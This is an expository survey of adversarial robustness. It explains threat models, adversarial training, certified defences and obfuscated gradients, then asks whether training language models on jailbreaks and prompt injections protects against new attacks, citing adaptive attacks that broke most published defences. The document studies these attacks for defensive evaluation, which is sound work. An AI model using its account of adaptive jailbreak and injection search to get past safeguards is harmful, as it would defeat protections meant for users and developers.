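# Safety guarantees that hold only against the attackers a method was trained or tested on

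## What does it mean to be safe against a class of attackers?

In machine learning, a defence is a method for keeping a system's behaviour acceptable while somebody tries to make it misbehave. The subject grew out of image recognition. Around 2013, two research groups independently found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input could make a trained classifier give the wrong answer, as Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on provably robust networks. Such inputs became known as adversarial examples. Language models later became targets too, through jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model into giving help that its developer trained it to refuse, and prompt injections, in which a third party plants text in a document or web page to turn the model away from the user's task.

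Anyone who proposes a defence makes a safety claim that covers only some attackers. The set it covers is called the attacker class, or "adversary family", and a written description of that set is a threat model. Much of the field's trouble comes from claims that cover fewer attackers than readers assume.

### The form of the claim

Write *f* for the defended system, *a* for an attacker and *A* for the attacker class. A guarantee then has this form:

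for every *a* in *A*, *f* survives *a*.

A weaker version puts a number on it: against every *a* in *A*, *f* survives at least 95% of attempts, say.

The usual definition of robustness for an image classifier specifies a class of attackers. In the version that Brau and colleagues give, a classifier *f* is ε-robust at an image *x* if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ whose distance from *x* is at most ε. Each attacker is an altered image *x*′, and the class is the ball of radius ε around *x*. The classifier fails the definition if it classifies any image in the ball differently from *x*, but images outside the ball don't count. The definition also doesn't require *f*(*x*) to be correct, so a classifier that is wrong about *x* can still be ε-robust there if it gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball.

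In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one either no experiment could contradict the defence's claim or almost any experiment would. They also judge attacks by the defence's threat model. Suppose a defence claims to withstand changes of up to 1.5 in Euclidean length. Someone who beats it with a change measured differently, such as one that moves no pixel by more than 0.1, has learned something useful about the defence's practical worth but has not broken it.

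Enlarging *A* strengthens the claim, since a system that is safe against a class of attackers is also safe against any smaller class inside it. But safety against one class does not imply safety against a larger class that contains it, or against a class that overlaps it only partly or not at all.

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked a Windows malware detector in two ways, both meant to pass malware off as harmless. The PGD attacker (projected gradient descent, a standard way of searching for damaging changes) had full knowledge of the network and could shift its numerical input features by a bounded amount. The MalGuise attacker knew almost nothing about the network but could query it for scores, and it rewrote the program file itself while keeping the program working. Against the undefended detector, PGD succeeded on 100% of malware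 samples and MalGuise on 13%. Training the detector on either attack cut that attack's success rate, to as low as 3.2% for PGD and 5.1% for MalGuise. But training on PGD gave no protection against MalGuise, and detectors trained on MalGuise stayed fully vulnerable to PGD. A transfer failure is a case like this, where a defence holds against its own class of attackers but fails outside it.

The result is a little surprising because the PGD attacker looks stronger than the MalGuise attacker. Carlini and colleagues note that robustness against an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness against one with less, but this assumes that both may make the same changes, and PGD and MalGuise make different ones.

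### The parts of an attacker class

Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker by goals, knowledge and capabilities, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses much the same scheme in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. "Capabilities" bundles several things that vary separately in practice. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), for example, separates the constraints on an attack from the computation it takes. Five parts are enough to pin a class down:

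- Goal: get a malicious program labelled harmless (the reverse mistake may not interest the attacker at all).
- Knowledge: the attacker knows the network's architecture but not its trained parameters.
- Access: the attacker can send queries to a deployed model and sees only the text that comes back.
- Permitted actions: the attacker may alter every pixel of an image, none of them by more than ε.
- Budget: the attacker gets 500 rounds of search with 512 queries in each, or 256,000 queries in all.

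Changing any one line makes a new class. For instance, access includes when the attacker can act. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, points out that adversarial training may harden a classifier against altered inputs without detecting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted earlier by corrupting the training data.

### Five methods and their attackers

Adversarial training generates attacks against a model during training and teaches the model to resist them. In its original setting, the attacker is a perturbation, a small change to an image chosen to do the most damage. Concept erasure alters a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes from each input, to remove a chosen attribute such as a person's gender. The attacker is a classifier meant to predict that attribute from the altered numbers. Unlearning changes a trained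 model so that certain data or knowledge no longer affects it. The attacker is anyone who fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) to bring the knowledge back.

In red-teaming, the attackers are people or models that search for inputs that make a system fail. This provides evidence for a claim about the system under test, but doesn't protect anything by itself. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. The attacker is the debater arguing for the wrong answer, and the judge must reach the right verdict despite its arguments.

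### What a guarantee can rest on

A proof can cover the whole class at once. The guarantee it yields for a particular model or input is a certificate, and Brau and colleagues explain one of the cheapest kinds. A function has Lipschitz constant *L* if its output never moves more than *L* times as far as its input. Take a classifier whose scores have a known *L*, run it once on an image, and note the winning score's lead over the runner-up. With distances measured in the ordinary Euclidean way, no change smaller than

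lead / (*L*√2)

can alter the answer. If *L* is 1 and the lead is 1.41, the safe radius is about 1. That single run settles the matter for infinitely many altered images, including ones that no attack algorithm would ever produce. The catch is that somebody has to build the network so that *L* is known and small, and then train it to have large leads. For ordinary networks the exact question of whether any harmful change exists within a given radius is NP-complete, meaning that nobody has an efficient general method for answering it.

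Training against samples from the class is a weaker basis for a safety claim. Adversarial training looks for the worst small change to each training image and corrects the model on it. This is a min–max problem, and the algorithm solves the inner maximisation only approximately, so Brau and colleagues list it as a method that increases robustness but certifies nothing. Developers hope that resistance to the samples generalises to the rest of the class. But generalisation in machine learning ordinarily relies on new cases resembling old ones, and an attacker has good reason to choose cases that don't.

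A claim of safety can also rest on a failed search, in which people tried to break the system and could not. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) observes that a test can never prove a defence robust and can at most fail to prove it broken. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the search was. For example, *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, reports running PISmith, an automated attack that learns from its successes. For most combinations of model and defence, the attack's reward stayed at exactly zero, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as robustness and limits its claim to attacks fixed in advance.

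Some systems combine these bases. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) proves that no attacker can authorise an action or redirect an operation, and attackers with an insider's knowledge failed to do either. Only measurements support the rest of its protection. The system defended 94% of the cases in a fixed test suite, and somewhat fewer when attackers adapted. Measurement is the more common basis, and in 2025 NIST described most mitigations as empirical, adopted because they appear to work.

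### From the attackers tested to the attackers claimed

The class of attackers covered by a safety claim can differ from the class the developer trained against, and both can differ from the class used in testing. A developer might claim protection from prompt injection, train on a few thousand generated injections, and test on the stock attacks that come with a public benchmark. The results measure protection only against those stock attacks. Applying them to prompt injection in general is extrapolation, and the error will predictably be toward overstating the protection.

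Let *s*(*a*) be the share of attempts by attacker *a* that the system survives. Let *A* be the class the claim names and *T* the attackers tested, all of them members of *A*. Then:

min of *s*(*a*) over *T* ≥ min of *s*(*a*) over *A*.

The lowest survival rate over *A* cannot be higher than the lowest over *T*, because the most damaging attacker in *T* also belongs to *A*. Suppose *A* contains three attackers, with survival rates of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40. An evaluator who tests only the first two reports a worst case of 0.95, when the true worst case is 0.40. Running the same two attackers on ten times as many inputs would make the 0.95 estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.40.

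Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make the same point in terms of loss in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate of a model's expected loss, but loss against one particular attacker is a lower bound on the true adversarial risk, so it can only understate that risk. They called the gap the model's "obscurity" to that attacker, and measured it for five image defences by using stronger attacks, including one that does not need the gradients (slope information) most attacks follow. One defence, which cleaned up images before classifying them, had 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its inventors had used and 0% under stronger attacks. Another, PixelDefend, fell from 75% to under 10%. The gap can also be small, as with an adversarially trained model that stayed close to its original 47%. At the other extreme, *Understanding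 the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) constructs a classifier with a measured risk of 0 and a true risk of 1, the largest gap possible.

### Attackers who know the defence

The attackers missing from a test are often the ones who would have reacted to the defence. An attacker fixes a static attack before knowing the defence, but revises an adaptive attack in response to it. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran both kinds on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Six fixed disguises worked on Anthropic's model Fable 5 in 17 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.04%. An adaptive search, in which another model kept rewriting the request based on the replies, worked on 393 of the 7,826 requests, or 5.02%. The first percentage counts attempts, six per request,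 but even if all 17 static successes were on different requests, the static attacks would have worked on only 0.2% of requests. On Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, the static attacks worked in 0.17% of attempts and the adaptive search worked on 8.52% of requests.

The gap is often wider for prompt injection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared a range of defences on the small model Qwen3-4B. The strongest static attack on each defence succeeded in 21.7% of test cases on average, and the strongest adaptive attack in 41.8%. Nasr and colleagues tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences for language models. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the attack success rates originally reported were mostly near zero.

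Static tests can rank defences in the wrong order. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), a defence called BCT did better than another, ACT, on static tests of the model GPT-OSS-20B, but under adaptive attack BCT let through 57.4% of injections and ACT 37.0%.

An adaptive search can still miss the strongest attack. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates adaptive injections, restored much of the attacker's success against most defences that had stopped static attacks. In a few cases, mainly where the defence was already weak, it did worse than the static attack. A real attacker could reuse the static attack there, so evaluations should report the higher of the two attack success rates.

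The convention of assuming that the attacker knows the defence comes from cryptography. In 1883, Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without harm. His reason was that an army issues its tables, codebooks and devices to many people and may lose one in any engagement. The key is an exception because correspondents can change it at will. Shannon made the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* in 1949 and called it "pessimistic and hence safe". He also thought it realistic in the long run, since users must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. Engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle well beyond ciphers. Petitcolas (2023) gives the general version in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*: every secret is a potential source of breakage,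 so a system should have few of them and make them easy to replace.

A trained model is hard to keep secret because its developer ships one version to everybody and cannot easily replace it. Carlini and colleagues do allow a defence to keep a secret, if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it with queries. Fresh random noise on each query meets these conditions, but a fixed random offset added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction. Non-disclosure gave little protection to MELON, a prompt-injection defence that relies on a hidden instruction. Nasr and colleagues reached a 76% success rate against it with no knowledge of how it worked and 95% with full knowledge. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accordingly do not accept a test with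 a fixed attack as evidence for any claim about an attacker who knows the defence.

Average performance also fails as a measure of safety against attackers, because it describes what happens when inputs arrive by chance. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. By most standards the system is superb, but an attacker who can search for the bad input and send it repeatedly can make it fail every time. Averaging over attackers has the same problem. If a defense scores 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 against three attacks, its mean is 0.78, but an attacker free to choose will use the third attack, which works 60% of the time.

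Averaging is still appropriate for whatever the attacker does not control. The standard definition of adversarial risk takes the worst permitted change to each ordinary input, such as a photograph, and then averages over the inputs, which are drawn at random rather than chosen by the attacker.

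## Does adversarial training protect image classifiers against other kinds of change?

Adversarial training makes an image classifier much harder to fool with the kind of change used in training. Its protection against other kinds ranges from substantial to none, depending on which kind was used in training and how large the changes were.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the standard recipe, which developers later adapted for language models. They started by writing down the attacker class. For each image *x*, a set *S* contains every change *δ* that the attacker may make. Training then looks for the network weights *θ* that solve

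min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

Here *L* is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label *y* a low probability, and E is the average over images. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change in *S* that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If training brought that average close to zero, hardly any image would have a change in *S* that fools the network, but the formula doesn't cover changes outside *S*.

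*S* usually contains all changes up to a certain size, called the budget. There are three common ways to measure size:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 0.1 lets the attacker alter every value in the image, each by at most 0.1.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line length: square the changes, add them up and take the square root.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs. The attacker can spend the whole budget on a few pixels and alter those heavily.

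### One training step

Mądry and colleagues trained one of their networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by up to 8. A training step went like this:

1. Take a batch of images and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Work out which direction of change in each pixel value would raise the loss, and move every value by 2 in that direction.
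3. Wherever a value now differs from the original by more than 8, pull it back to 8.
4. Repeat items 2 and 3 until the attack has taken seven steps.
5. Give the altered images their original labels and update the weights to lower the loss on them.

Items 2 to 4 are projected gradient descent (PGD), although the attacker is really climbing, since the aim is a higher loss. In symbols, each move is

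*x* ← Π( *x* + *α* · sign(∇*L*) ),

where *α* is the step size, ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Π is the pulling back in item 3.

Seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) are not proven to find the worst change. To test the search, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, so a network that resists PGD would resist them all. The quality of the search matters. When they trained networks against an attack that takes a single large step, the networks learned to resist that attack but, at large budgets, had no resistance to PGD with the same budget.

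With PGD training, the CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 45.8% of images under the strongest attack tested and 87.3% of unaltered images, compared with 95.2% of unaltered images for the same design with ordinary training. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the PGD-trained network was 89.3% accurate when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

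### Two classifiers with the same guarantee

Success against one class of changes may reveal little about success against another, as a simple example shows. Suppose two linear classifiers each multiply 100 inputs by weights and add up the results, and that on a certain image both totals clear the decision threshold by 2. Classifier A gives every input a weight of 0.1, while classifier B gives one input a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of zero.

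With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker's best move is to push every input by 0.1 in the harmful direction. This reduces the classifier's margin by 0.1 times the sum of its absolute weights, which is 0.1 × (100 × 0.1) = 1 for A and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for B. Both keep a margin of 1, so both still classify the image correctly. Their margins would also shrink equally at any other ℓ∞ budget, so no ℓ∞ test on this image could tell them apart.

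An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 does the most damage by changing each input in proportion to its weight. This reduces the margin by the budget times the ℓ2 norm of the weights. A loses √(100 × 0.1²) = 1 and still classifies correctly, while B loses 10 and fails. An ℓ1 attacker would spend the entire budget on the input with the largest weight, which would widen the gap between A and B.

| Attacker's budget | Margin A loses | Margin B loses |
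|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 1 (holds) | 1 (holds) |
| ℓ2 of 1 | 1 (holds) | 10 (fails) |
| ℓ1 of 1 | 0.1 (holds) | 10 (fails) |

ℓ∞ robustness depends only on the sum of the weights, so nothing in ℓ∞ training favours A over B.

### Changes measured in a different way

Classifier A withstands all three attackers in the table. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some tasks no such classifier exists, so no training method could find one for those tasks.

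In their example, a classifier must decide whether a label is plus or minus. One strong feature usually matches the label, while many weak features each correlate with it very slightly and are useful only together. A small ℓ∞ change can reverse all the weak features' correlations without affecting the strong feature, and an ℓ1 change of 2 can flip the strong feature without affecting the weak ones. If an input's strong feature points to plus and its weak features point to minus, it could be a plus example after the ℓ∞ attack or a minus example after the ℓ1 attack. The classifier cannot tell which, so any answer is wrong in one of the two cases. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore sum to exactly 100%, and on average it does no better than always guessing the same label.

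Photographs are far more complicated than this, and Tramèr and Boneh did not treat the theorem as proof that the conflict is unavoidable in practice. But they found a milder conflict in experiments on CIFAR-10. A network trained on ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 16.4% against ℓ1 attacks. Its accuracy was about 9% against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels, little better than the 5.9% of an undefended network. A network trained on rotations and shifts had about 83% accuracy against those changes and 0% against ℓ∞ attacks.

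Robustness can also transfer mostly in one direction. In the same experiments, a network trained against ℓ1 attacks scored 66.2% against them and 53.4% against ℓ∞ attacks, where an undefended network scored 0%. So even these experiments don't show that robustness never transfers between norms.

### Larger changes of the same kind

An attacker can also leave the class by making a bigger change of the familiar kind. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate CIFAR-10 networks at several ℓ∞ budgets and attacked each with 20 steps of PGD at every budget. These are some of the accuracies for one network design, in percent:

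| Budget in training | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.1 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2/255 | 91.1 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

The accuracy of the network trained at 2/255 falls from 79.3% to 28.7% when the attacker's budget rises from 2/255 to 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 is only 3.5 points less accurate than that network against attacks at 2/255, because every change within 2/255 is also within 8/255. Its wider protection reduces its accuracy on unaltered images, where it is 11 points behind the undefended network.

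Hou and Liu propose a single network that takes the expected attack budget as an extra input and adjusts to it. On CIFAR-10 it matched or beat the specialists at nearly every budget, and they report that it stays robust when the stated budget is wrong. It did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, where, with a wider network, it had 21.8% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the specialist.

The malware detectors that Li and colleagues trained also lost protection at larger budgets. PGD beat a detector trained at 2/255 only 3.2% of the time when the attacks were also limited to 2/255, but 75.9% of the time when the attacker's budget rose to 8/255. At that larger budget, PGD beat a detector trained at 8/255 12.1% of the time.

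Defences weaken at different rates as the attack budget (the largest change allowed) grows, so the choice of a single budget for a benchmark partly determines which defence ranks first. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues varied the budget in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), 17 defences moved by at least five places in the CIFAR-10 rankings under ℓ2 attacks, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞ attacks. They recommend plotting accuracy against the size of the change, which also shows how large a change each defence can withstand.

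### Changes that no one anticipated

Real attackers need not keep their changes within the norms that researchers use for mathematical convenience. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and tested them on attacks that included warping, altered JPEG compression, and fog and snow placed to reduce accuracy the most. They scored each model against each attack by comparing its accuracy, across six sizes of change, with the best accuracy that training on that attack could achieve. A score of 100 means the model is about as accurate as one trained against that attack.

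An undefended model scored an average of 14.0 against six attacks outside the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 classes. ℓ∞ training with a budget of 4 on the 0 to 255 scale raised this average to 42.3, but increasing the budget to 32 lowered it to 31.8. Over that same range, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, so a developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have seen steady improvement. ℓ2 training did better, with a best average of 50.7, but models trained on a particular attack scored above 80 against that attack.

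Training without an adversary also gave some protection. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each training image, raised the average for one network from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarial training gives a larger gain but usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

More recent evidence is somewhat more encouraging. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 1,440 combinations of network, training method and dataset, all trained with ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. It tested them on unaltered images, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and everyday corruptions such as blur and noise. On two of the six datasets, the best network kept more than 80% accuracy in every test. With full training, networks that ranked high on one test also tended to rank high on the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8. This correlation is weaker evidence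 of transfer than it looks, because some pretrained networks are better than others at everything, including unaltered images, and that alone would produce similar rankings.

Li and colleagues' malware detectors are at the other extreme, as no protection carried over between PGD and MalGuise. The detector turns a program file into an image before classifying it. PGD makes a small change to every pixel of that image, whereas MalGuise changes a few scattered regions, so defending against one is largely unrelated to defending against the other. The evidence is weaker for the six PGD-trained detectors. MalGuise beat them 10% to 15% of the time, but it had succeeded only 13% of the time with no defence in place, so there was little room to show an improvement.

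### Training on several kinds at once

One response is to train on more kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh generated every kind for each training image and trained on whichever did the most damage. They then let the attacker choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 for each test image. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on both had 61.1% accuracy against this attacker, compared with 16.4% for a network trained only on ℓ∞ and 53.1% for one trained only on ℓ1. However, it was less accurate against each single attack than the network trained only on that attack, with 65.7% rather than 71.0% against ℓ∞ and 62.5% rather than 66.2% against ℓ1.

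Accuracy fell much more on MNIST. Networks trained against only ℓ∞, ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks scored 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% respectively against the attack they were trained on, but a network trained against all three scored 52.4% when the attacker could choose among them. The computation required also grows in proportion to the number of kinds of attack.

Training on two kinds of change doesn't necessarily protect a classifier against mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who splits the budget, for example using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted ℓ∞ change on the same image. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both kinds had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to pick one and 56.0% when the attacker could blend them. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Blending ℓ∞ with ℓ1 made less difference, which fits their proof that blending these two gives the attacker no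 advantage against linear classifiers.

Training on more kinds of attack also doesn't reliably protect against kinds left out of training. Kang and colleagues trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together, which took twice the computing power of ℓ2 training and raised the average score against unforeseen attacks from 50.7 to 50.9.

Better training methods can shrink the cost. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, trained one copy of a network on ℓ∞ changes and another on ℓ2 changes, and periodically averaged the two sets of weights and gave the result back to both copies. Their results on CIFAR-10 for one network design, in percent, were:

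| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.3 | 44.4 | 57.0 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2, ordinary joint training | 85.6 | 39.5 | 61.3 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2, averaged copies | 86.9 | 46.2 | 65.1 |

Ordinary joint training improved ℓ2 robustness but reduced ℓ∞ robustness, while the averaged copies did better than ℓ∞ training in every column. So at least part of the conflict came from the training method. On ImageNet, however, the gains were only one or two points. The paper also reports a "union" score of 55.7% for the averaged copies, but this is the mean of the two attack columns. Against an attacker who can choose the norm, the network's accuracy would be at most 46.2%.

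Another option is to combine separate defences, but Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two image classifiers, each robust to one kind of change, may be robust to neither. Combining defences is more promising in malware detection, where the attacker wants only one kind of mistake, malware classified as harmless. Li and colleagues suggest running two specialised detectors and raising the alarm if either flags a file, so an attacker would have to fool both with the same file. They have not tested the idea, and it could increase false alarms.

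### What a certificate covers

All the evidence so far comes from attacks that people ran. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed how to prove robustness for large image classifiers. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs an existing classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer.

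Let *σ* be the spread of the noise, *p*₁ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and *p*₂ the probability that it gets the runner-up. Then no change with an ℓ2 length below

*R* = (*σ*/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂) )

can alter the answer of the smoothed classifier. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If *σ* is 0.5, *p*₁ is 0.9 and *p*₂ is 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

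The formula works because changing the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with *σ*, the old and new distributions of copies overlap heavily, so the share of copies with the winning answer can't fall quickly. It falls fastest when a flat boundary separates the winning answer from the runner-up and the attacker moves the image straight toward it. Even then, the share in this example falls from 90% to 50% only after a shift of 1.28 × *σ* = 0.64.

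The underlying classifier can be any network, since the proof uses only how often each answer occurs. The defender estimates *p*₁ by sampling, so the certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers on 49% of ImageNet test images against ℓ2 changes smaller than 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.64 is small, and the certificate doesn't cover changes beyond it. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values. Changing each by 1/255, which nobody would notice, gives an ℓ2 length of √150,528 / 255 = 1.52, well outside the radius. Geometric changes go much further. If a white line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide moves sideways by one pixel on a black background, 20 pixels go from white to black and 20 from black to white, for an ℓ2 length of √40 = 6.3. Rotating a picture also moves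 its edges. The certificate doesn't show whether the smoothed classifier would withstand a rotation, so a successful rotation attack would not reveal a mistake in the proof.

### Defences that never held

Some defences fail against changes they claim to cover, but the original tests don't reveal this because the attack used can't find those changes. If a defence makes the gradient useless, for example by adding a step with no slope, an attack like PGD can miss damaging changes within the budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called this problem obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks designed to work around the problem broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the budgets the defences' inventors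 had set. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

Very large budgets offer a simple check on whether an attack is strong enough to test a defence. If the budget lets an attacker change every pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn any picture the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at a budget of 0.7. The attack used to test it must have missed changes that would have fooled the classifier.

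Adversarial training can hide gradients too, as Tramèr and Boneh found on MNIST, where most pixels are pure black or pure white. A network trained on ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 learns filters that ignore pixel values below 0.3, so changing black pixels within that limit has little effect. This protects the network against ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the filters have zero gradient below it, so PGD gets little information about which pixels to change. With an ℓ2 limit of 2, PGD left the network with 78.1% accuracy. Adding other attacks, including one that uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 11.3%.

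Mądry and colleagues relied on PGD when they reported that their MNIST network also resisted ℓ2 changes. Under PGD alone, Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network would even have ranked above their ℓ2-trained network, which scored 74.7% under PGD and 71.8% under all the ℓ2 attacks together.

Protection against one attack also failed to carry over fully to other attacks using the same kind of change, even when the network had trained on that kind. The MNIST network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes had 75.7% accuracy against ℓ2 PGD but 56.0% against the full set of ℓ2 attacks. Part of the effect of training was to make PGD's search less successful, while many harmful changes could still fool the network.

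## Does training language models on known attacks protect them against new ones?

Training a language model on known attacks usually protects it against similar ones. How well the training protects against less similar attacks depends largely on how varied the training attacks were, and much of the protection can disappear once an attacker adapts to the trained model.

### No agreed set of changes

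Mądry and colleagues could define the set *S* of image changes that their network had to withstand. Nobody has an equivalent for text. Counting changed words is a poor way to judge whether two prompts ask for the same thing, since adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can preserve the meaning even if every word changes. Without a sensible measure of distance, developers can't define a ball of radius ε to train on. In practice, the attacker class consists of the attacks the developer collected or generated, plus an unknown number of others that resemble them.

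Attacks are also harder to find in text than in images. PGD finds damaging changes to an image quickly and fairly reliably, but Nasr and colleagues describe automated attacks on language models as slow and expensive, and skilled people routinely outperform them. So a developer who wants to train on the worst attack in the class usually can't find it.

A model can refuse a jailbreak, but a prompt injection comes from someone other than the user, so the model must ignore the planted instructions and still finish the user's task.

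### Three ways to train

The simplest scheme is to fine-tune the model on a fixed set of attacks. The developer collects them, pairs each with the response the model should have given, and trains the model to produce those responses. The attacks don't change as the model improves, so the model can score well just by learning to recognise them.

Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from prompt to answer, and leaves the text alone. The version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats the model as an early part *f*, which turns a prompt *x* into activations, and a later part *g*, which turns activations into an answer. Each training prompt comes with a harmless answer *y* and a harmful answer *ỹ*. PGD looks for a change *δ*, with an ℓ2 length of at most ε, that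 makes

*g*( *f*(*x*) + *δ* )

likely to produce *ỹ*. Training then adjusts the weights so that the same disturbed activations lead to *y* instead.

This again defines the attacker class precisely, as the ball of radius ε around the activations, and gradients work well for searching it. But real attackers type text, and a prompt could push the activations further than ε. Nobody knows which prompts stay inside the ball, so robustness within it doesn't guarantee robustness to any particular set of prompts.

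In self-play, an attacking model and a defending model train against each other. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI did this for prompt injection, using about as much computing power as it spends on the main reinforcement learning (training by reward) of a flagship model. One round goes roughly like this:

1. Give the defender a task, such as researching a question on the web, and give the attacker a goal, such as getting private data out.
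2. Let the attacker try drafts on the defender and then submit one attack. It may alter only a single search result or other tool output, or a few unimportant files.
3. Give the attacker nothing if it broke these rules.
4. Run the defender on its task with the attack in place.
5. Reward the attacker for reaching its goal, reward the defender for resisting and completing its task, and update both models.

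Once the defender resists one kind of attack, the attacker gains nothing by repeating it and has to find another. The attacks in the training set therefore keep changing, as they do in the training method for images.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences with adaptive attacks, but only three of the defences were models trained on attacks. The others added instructions to the prompt, filtered inputs and outputs, or relied on a hidden check. The results below are the shares of test cases in which the best adaptive attack succeeded.

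| Type of defence | Defences | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
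| | MELON | 95% |

The benchmarks differ between defences, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show that training on attacks fared no better than measures that take far fewer resources. In AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles tasks such as email and banking, the stock attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. A search that kept revising its attacks raised this to 96% in the same setting.

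Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, however much effort it took, so they picked the attack method most likely to beat it and put no tight limit on computing power. An attacker with only a handful of attempts would do worse. Human attackers did better than automated search on a selected subset of the defences, where search succeeded 69% of the time and the people in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time.

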